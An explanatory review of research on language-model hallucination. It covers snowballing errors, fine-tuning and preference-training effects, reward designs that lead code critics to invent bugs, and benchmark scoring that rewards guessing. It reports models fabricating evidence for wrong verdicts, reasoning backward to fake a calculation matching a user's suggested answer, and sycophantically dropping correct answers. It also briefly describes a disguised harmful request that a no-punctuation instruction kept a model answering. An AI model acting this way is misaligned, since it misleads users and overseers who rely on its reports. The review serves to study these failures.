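Zhang, Press and colleagues tested this effect on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began about 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98% that way. Working out whether a large number is prime takes many steps, but a model that answers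 immediately has to do all the work in a single pass through its layers.

The models often answered wrongly and then made up evidence. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then asked the models about each false claim separately in a new session. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The researchers call these errors snowballed hallucinations, because the models seemed to make them to stay consistent with an earlier mistake rather than for lack of knowledge.

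But the recognition rates may be too high. In the paper's printed examples, the correct answer to each checking question was "no", as in "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" A model inclined to say "no" would therefore appear to recognise its mistakes. Adding an equal number of questions whose correct answer is "yes" would show how much this inclination raised the rates.

A model sometimes reverses its first answer. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then described it as correct. Lindsey and colleagues saw Claude 3.5 Haiku begin to answer a disguised harmful request and then change course at the start of its second sentence. Features that mark a new sentence helped produce the word "However". When the user told the model not to use punctuation, it tended to keep answering for longer. The need to stay grammatical and consistent seems to make it harder for a model to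 reverse course before a sentence ends.

Commitment explains why a false verdict is likely to come with a false rationale, but not why the verdict was false, so it can't account for the higher false-alarm rates under Jin and Chen's longer prompts. A request such as "list the errors" may commit the model even sooner. If the reply starts with the number 1, the natural continuation is a description of an error, and the reply has no obvious place for stating that there are none. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) also treats a user's false premise as a possible start of a snowball.

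### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in long factual answers from newer models. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim (1.71 times the rate). In the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, the rates were about 74% and 80%. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims, but each one raised the risk of another by more.

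The paper's title and its claim that "bigger language models are less reliable" are misleading. On one set of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. However, the relative increase in errors from the start of an answer to the end was greater in larger models.

Some subjects are harder than others, which could make errors cluster even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. But neighbouring claims might still concern the same difficult detail.

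An intervention gives better evidence of cause. While a model wrote its answer, Chakrabarti compared its token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two disagreed sharply, he adjusted the probabilities to reduce how much the disagreement varied between possible tokens, while keeping its average the same. This removed 35–74% of the later unsupported claims across six models. Making the adjustment only in the words between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, since the method uses its probabilities. The paper has a single author, and other researchers have yet to confirm its results.

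If the same thing happens in reviews, one invented fault would make another more likely, so asking for a long list of criticisms would be riskier than asking for the most serious one. This is only a prediction, because the answers in Chakrabarti's study were factual descriptions.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to their questions. The models then answered all the senator questions correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a snowballed hallucination, in which an early mistake in the reasoning led to others.

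Later studies found smaller or less consistent benefits:

- *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) had models check factual claims. Putting the justification before the verdict raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%.
- Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested models that answer questions about images. Only the larger models reasoned reliably before answering, and putting the answer first led to fewer formatting errors.
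- *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to improve reasoning stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first. This result comes from a single puzzle.

The differences make sense if the benefit depends on how much work the question requires. A model can't test whether a large number is prime in one step, but it may be able to judge a simple factual claim before writing any reasons. Judging `largest` might take only one step, while judging a long program with several loops is more like testing the large number.

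A model may settle on an answer early even when its reasoning comes first on the page. This is easy to see in diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a reply in any order. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* found that one such model, LLaDA-8B, settled on its verdict in the first few steps whether the prompt asked for the verdict first or last. Longer reasoning did not help, and at the longest setting accuracy fell from 86% to 74%. On mathematics problems, though, *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that three diffusion models became more accurate when they had to delay a one-word answer.

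Models that write one token at a time can settle on an answer more gradually. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gave models puzzles with more than one solution, cut their reasoning off at different points and sampled new continuations. Commitment to one solution grew over much of the reasoning and jumped when the model first tried out an assumption. A model that writes "Suppose the loop skips the first element" while reviewing code might be more likely to report that fault, but the study did not include reviews.

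A model can also reason backwards from an answer the user suggests. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, and the attribution graph showed that it divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the answer correctly whatever the user suggested.

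Asking a model to reason before judging may therefore help little if the request already says the work is faulty. A model that can't easily check the work could work backward to steps that lead to a fault, just as it worked backward to a cosine that led to 4. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model used the suggested answer, because their method doesn't show why attention heads attend to one part of a prompt over another.

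### Testing the link to criticism

None of these studies examined what happens inside a model when someone asks it to criticise correct work, so it is a hypothesis that the same mechanisms produce invented criticism.

The recognition mechanism is the hardest to apply to code reviews. It depends on whether a name is familiar, but a model reviewing `largest` has the whole function in its context. The mechanism may still be relevant, because the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active when the assistant corrects or questions the premise of a user's question, as a model must when a user asks for the errors in a correct program. A harsh request might suppress those features, or they might play no part in reviews.

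Over-compliance seems easier to apply, but it could either increase or reduce invented faults. Amplifying the H-Neurons made models follow false premises, which should lead them to invent more faults. It also made them rely more on the text they were given, and a model that sticks closely to the code should be less likely to misdescribe it.

Researchers could test these ideas on an open model whose internal activity they can change. They would need several hundred programs that pass thorough tests and as many with known bugs. The model would review each program once after a neutral request and once after a request for harsh criticism, with a clear option to report no fault. Researchers would identify the H-Neurons using trivia questions, as Gao and colleagues did, then check whether the activity of these neurons predicts which complaints about the programs are false.

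They would then reduce and amplify the H-Neurons' activity, and do the same with random neurons from the same layers and with neurons strongly correlated with the H-Neurons. They would need to measure both false alarms and misses. If weakening the H-Neurons cut false alarms from 60% to 30% while misses stayed at 5%, the model would have become better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. If misses rose to 40%, it might just have become more reluctant to report faults. Over-compliance would be a good explanation for the errors invented after harsh requests only if changing the H-Neurons had a larger effect after the harsh request than after the neutral one, and a larger effect than changing the random neurons.

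Researchers could test whether a model invents errors to support a verdict it has already given by supplying the first word of its reply. They would ask it whether a correct program works and compare its replies when it continues from "Yes", continues from "No", or reasons before giving a verdict. In a new session, the model would judge each of its complaints, mixed with an equal number of true complaints about faulty programs. If it rejected the false complaints and accepted the true ones, it could recognise the errors it had invented to support "No".

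*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers a way to measure whether asking for reasons before the verdict would help. It tracks the probabilities of the possible answers while the model writes its reasoning, and finds the point after which the eventual answer stays clearly ahead. If a harsh request puts "faulty" ahead before the model has examined any of the program, putting the verdict last would probably not prevent the false alarm.

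## How later training encourages guessing and fault-finding

Base models already make things up, but post-training can change how often a model guesses or declines to answer. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on example answers. They then train it on people's preferences between answers, and many finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

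In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good answers to a set of prompts. The people or models that write these answers may include facts the base model never learned, such as the birthday of a little-known poet. Even if the answers are correct, many such examples could teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question many times, each time with one of ten sets of sample questions and answers in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

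The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known fact raised it.

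Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy even on questions that the base model had consistently got right. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of these questions correctly when training was stopped early, but only 55.8% after full training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming an organisation's founder. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

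In another test, half of the training facts were unknown, and the researchers replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". After full training, this model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from about 61% of all questions to 21%, while correct answers fell only from 39% to 34%.

### Habit or interference?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in newer models but explained it differently. They argue that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already stores. To test this, they taught a model the countries of made-up places. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two further groups, identifier tokens replaced one or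 two of the ordinary tokens in each name.

The table shows the results after the model learned 10,000 facts of each type. Similarity measures how closely the model's internal vectors for the new names resemble those for real cities.

| Type of new name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
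| City-like name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the fall was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for random identifiers, though the model learned the new facts completely in both cases. If the harm came only from a habit of answering unfamiliar questions, the model should have picked up that habit just as well from the random identifiers.

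Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. When the network learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for other places:

change in Milan's score for Greece ≈ size of the update × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The overlap is the inner product of the two places' internal vectors. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so enough of these updates can make the model place Milan in Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports experiments that fit this account, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

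However, Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model responds to questions it could never answer, where the habit of guessing may matter most.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide evidence on those questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on general instructions and varied the share of factual claims in the example answers that the base model already knew. Every version of the training set had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and the same 302 with refusals. They then asked the model for biographies of 500 people:

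| Share of claims the base model knew | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |

The last model declined about 200 more biographies. A learned habit explains this more easily than interference between stored facts does, because none of the example answers used to train this model went beyond its knowledge. The number of claims per answer also varied somewhat between the versions, but probably not enough to cause such a large difference. Habit and interference are compatible explanations, since fine-tuning could both damage old facts and encourage guesses about new ones.

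Raising the share of claims the base model knew from zero to half made almost no difference, which suggests that a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to teach guessing. In the original dataset, about 21% of the factual claims were unknown to the base model, and the model trained on it declined only four biography requests.

Example reviews could have a similar effect. If an expert's review in the training data reports a real bug that the model can't detect, the model learns to report bugs confidently without detecting them. It may then do the same when the code is correct.

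### How preference training could reward invented faults

In the next stage, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the classic version, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should predict people's choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

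new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Many developers now use a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

A slight preference for apparent thoroughness could have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reviewing the correct function `largest` outputs "I find no error" 90% of the time and a detailed list of invented faults 10% of the time. The people comparing the reviews are in a hurry and choose the list 60% of the time, so the reward model scores the list about 0.41 higher. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the list by about 58, and the model now produces it 86% of the time.

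Real preference data have biases of this general kind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes chose well-written sycophantic answers over correct ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the improvement credited to this kind of training came from longer answers. Neither study measured preferences between true and invented criticism.

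### Where sycophancy appears in training

To show that a stage of training causes a behaviour, researchers need to compare the model before and after that stage. Many have nonetheless concluded from findings like those above that preference training causes sycophancy. For example, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from this conclusion in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. It used three tests of sycophancy. SycEval was used to measure how often a model abandons correct answers. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinion, and 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, for example by validating feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.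 All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
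| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On ELEPHANT, nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of fine-tuning. On SycEval, the base models were the most sycophantic, but their scores are less reliable because base models produce more malformed replies.

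Yang and colleagues stress that the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. That figure understates the later changes on the Perez test, because a model with no bias would still score 50%. Tülu scored 34.8 points above that level after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so its bias after the first stage was only 83% of its bias after the second. OLMo's biggest rise on this test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

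The results are good evidence that preference training isn't needed for sycophancy, at least in small models, but weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems. All three developers used DPO or a variant of it, so the study did not test reinforcement learning against a reward model. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had been through preference training. The small models could therefore have copied sycophancy that preference training produced in the larger ones.

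Sycophancy can also produce false reasons. Feng and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually made models less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested, but the reasoning sometimes contained calculation errors or made-up facts that supported the user's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with reasoning, abandoning 17.2% of its correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one, compared with 8.1% without reasoning.

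### Reinforcement learning and abstention

When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly, typically giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Benchmarks that grade answers this way also encourage guessing.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models problems that had no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After this training, refusals fell by more than 80% in some models.

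They repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable word problems after each kind of training.

| Model | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |
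| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |

The change worked for every model except the smallest. It also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of these. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than five points, but by up to ten on a set of 40 competition problems. All the solvable test problems were mathematical, so the tests didn't measure whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

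Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce abstention in newer models. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on the same 500 biographies. The model declined to write 9 of them after fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The share of supported claims in the biographies it did write rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then to 51.8%. Preference training produced most of the increase in refusals, so it can also teach a model to guess less.

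Developers can also reward models directly for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and also rewarded it for identifying the missing information. The model improved at both and still performed well on answerable questions.

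### Training critics on planted bugs

Some developers train models specifically to find faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes one such model, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it during a review. They also rated different critiques of the same code, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their ratings. Because the researchers knew about the inserted bugs, they could check whether a critique mentioned them.

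On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching more and inventing more. They generated many critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

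reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

Raising λ favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs and more false ones. The effect is much like lowering the threshold for reporting a bug.

A critic trained only on programs with inserted bugs could report a fault every time and always be right that one existed. It also needs faultless examples to learn when to report nothing.

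Good examples are hard to collect, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found when they built *FindTheFlaws*, a set of correct and flawed solutions for testing critics. One part contains 648 Python programs, about half correct. For each program, GPT-4 wrote an explanation that reached the right verdict, sometimes after a prompt that revealed it. Programmers found problems in 323 of these explanations. If developers chose training reviews by verdict alone, many could therefore contain false reasons.

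### When finding bugs pays too well

A model can learn to invent bugs even when many of the programs in its training set are correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a bug. The model could answer "correct" and receive a fixed reward b, whether or not the function was correct. Or it could answer "buggy" and supply an input that should make the function fail. A program then ran the function on that input, and the model received a reward r only if the function failed.

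Under this scheme, an invented bug earns nothing. If a model said that `largest` fails on the list 9, 4, 2, the function would return the correct answer, 9, when the checker ran it, and the model would get a reward of zero, whereas answering "Correct" would have earned b.

The training method generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If there are n answers and the model says "buggy" with probability h, the average push toward "buggy" is

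(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for "buggy" − average reward for "correct")

Let p be the chance that the model's counterexample works on a buggy program. The last term is then pr − b for a buggy program and −b for a correct one. If pr is less than b, training on either kind of program pushes the model toward answering "correct". The model can end up approving nearly everything, because the certain reward for missing a bug is larger than the expected reward for reporting it.

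If pr is three times b, a buggy program pushes the model toward answering "buggy" with a strength of 2b, while a correct program pushes it away from that answer with a strength of only b. The model doesn't learn about each program separately, so what it learns from buggy programs also affects its verdicts on correct ones. If that effect carried over completely and the other terms were equal, the two pushes would balance at pr = 2b. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the balance near pr = 2.2b.

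The results matched this prediction. When pr was twice b, both models accepted correct programs about as often as before the training. When pr was three times b, they accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs and called the rest buggy.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that a training reward can cause invented criticism. Half the programs were faultless, so it also shows that adding faultless examples isn't enough to prevent the problem. Developers also have to balance the reward for finding a real bug against the reward for recognising correct work. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, some schemes make the problem worse by giving partial credit for a well-formed counterexample even when the check rejects it.

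The two models are small, and the researchers chose unusually generous rewards to test their theory. Companies seldom publish the rewards they use to train commercial models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models have the same problem.

### Training data and character traits

Training can also shift broader traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, studied this in *Persona Vectors*. To find a direction for hallucination inside a model, they gave it instructions that encouraged made-up answers and instructions that discouraged them. They then subtracted its average internal activity in the second case from that in the first:

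persona vector = average activity when making things up − average activity when not

Steering the model with this vector made it invent more.

They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a range of datasets, including some with made-up answers and some with other faults, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems. After each run, they measured how far the model's activity had moved along the vector, and another model rated its replies for hallucination. The further the activity had moved, the more the model made up. Across the traits they studied, which also included sycophancy, the correlation between this movement and the trait's rating ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Some datasets raised the hallucination score even though they weren't designed to.

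Yang and colleagues used a similar method to look for the sources of sycophancy. They found a direction that separates agreement with a user from disagreement, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

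These scores may partly reflect a friendly tone. The highest-scoring datasets often involved personas and contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", which have little to do with abandoning a correct answer. Amplifying the direction roughly doubled the sycophancy ratings of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but barely changed OLMo 3's.

The preference data also favoured sycophancy to some extent, although the models had acquired most of it before preference training. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy direction more, on average, than the rejected ones did.

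## How scoring rewards a guess over "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues' training experiment gave one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Most benchmarks grade finished models the same way, and developers use the scores to decide which model or training method to keep. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason models still guess after post-training.

If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, its expected score for answering is

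p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know" scores 0, so answering scores higher on average whenever the answer has any chance of being correct. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays will, on average, gain one point and make 364 false statements.

Counting only correct answers can rank a model that guesses above one that makes fewer false statements. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 400, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 40 right. The model that guesses scores 64% and the other scores 60%, although the first has made 360 false statements and the second has made none.

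The Nature version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and has an error rate above 75%, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

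### Ten influential benchmarks

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten well-known benchmarks treat abstention. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which uses real programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard questions from many fields.

| Benchmarks | How they grade an answer | Credit for "I don't know" |
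|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Must be equivalent to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the reply follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | The code change must pass tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model gives a score from 1 to 10 | Partial |

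Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct, which slightly increases the reward for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks, a small sample that they chose for influence. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" can be the right answer. One tells a story in which a Christian and a Muslim both run from a bombing, then asks who probably planted the bomb. The survey also includes tasks where abstaining makes little sense, such as writing a summary without commas in IFEval, because they don't depend on a fact the model might not know.

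### Making wrong answers cost something

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If an error costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0, so a model should answer only when the expected score is positive.

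| Confidence target t | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first version of the 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. With that penalty, answering would score better on average than "I don't know" whenever confidence is above 67%. The Nature version uses 3.

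Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Some school and university entrance exams use them, including India's JEE, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains may score higher or lower than one that usually guesses, depending on a penalty size that neither model was given. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well at every penalty level by guessing when wrong answers lose no points and abstaining when they lose many.

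Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucination on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Under ordinary grading, the method reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher than the models' ordinary answers at every error penalty from 0 to 9.

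The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used a different version of the method there. Abstaining can't raise the score at that penalty, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The experiment also compares scores only for existing models, and nobody trained a model under the new rules. It therefore shows which method a developer would prefer, but not whether developers would then produce models that hallucinate less.

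The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all of them still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the prompt had set 75% as the confidence threshold for answering. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't apply the rule.

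### Scoring a search for faults

The following is an inference from Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic, since they do not discuss tests of criticism. Suppose a test gives a reviewer one point for each real fault it finds and subtracts nothing for false alarms. Reporting a suspicion that has probability p of being right then adds p points on average, and leaving it out adds nothing. The best strategy is to report every suspicion, however weak.

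For example, a reviewer might have ten suspicions about a paper: one that is 80% likely to be right, two that are 40% likely and seven that are 5% likely.

| What the reviewer reports | Expected real faults | Expected false alarms | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten suspicions | 1.95 | 8.05 | 1.95 | −6.10 |
| Only the strongest | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

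If every paper in the test has a planted error, the answer "I find no error" never gets credit, just like "I don't know" on a factual benchmark.

Existing tests of criticism have this weakness to different degrees. *FLAWS* allows a reviewer up to ten guesses at the planted error, so a reviewer that finds it can also raise nine false alarms without lowering its score on that measure. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* also has the weakness because it measures only recall. SPOT and the panel used by Zubeldia and colleagues do expose false alarms. So do Jin and Chen's experiment and *RTLReviewBench*, which both include correct work.

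Including correct work in a test changes the incentive, because "no error" can then be the right answer. If the test grades only the verdict and gives one point for each correct verdict, a reviewer should call the work faulty when it thinks the chance of a fault is above 50%. A reviewer that always says "faulty" will still score well if most of the items are faulty.

The right penalty for a false alarm depends on what the review is for. If a real find saves V hours of work and a false alarm wastes C hours, a suspicion is worth reporting when the probability p that it is correct is greater than C/(V + C). For a security flaw that would take 99 hours to clean up, against one hour to check a false lead, the threshold is 1%. For a bug that would take only one hour to fix, it is 50%. A test that penalized false alarms heavily could therefore make a model worse at security audits. A model can report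 a weak suspicion without inventing anything if it says the suspicion is weak, but a score that treats "this might overflow, please check" and "this overflows" as the same answer does not reward it for saying so.

### Current hallucination rates

Two recent benchmarks produce widely different figures for how often leading models hallucinate, mainly because they count different things.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. To limit costs, they tested each model on 500 of them: 100 from each of the first three subjects and all 200 on programming. Another model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The prompts required citations for factual claims. In the first three subjects, an LLM judge extracted individual claims, looked up the cited sources and read the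 full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't exist, or if a real source didn't support the claim. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counted as a hallucination.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so in those the judge looked for packages, imports and function calls that don't exist. If it found even one, the whole response counted as hallucinated. The headline rate is the simple average of the four subjects' rates, so it mixes shares of claims with shares of responses.

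| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 was the best result of any configuration. Fan and colleagues chose difficult and often obscure subjects, so the figure doesn't mean that 30% of what the model tells ordinary users is false. The judge also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

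On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the sources still didn't support 29.5% of the claims, so an answer with a working link can easily look better checked than it is.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and made things up more often about the real ones. The researchers suggest scoring could explain this, since a guess about a real item has some chance of being right. Another possible explanation is the network's recognition mechanism. Regardless of scoring, a slightly familiar name could suppress the refusal, as Karpathy's did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

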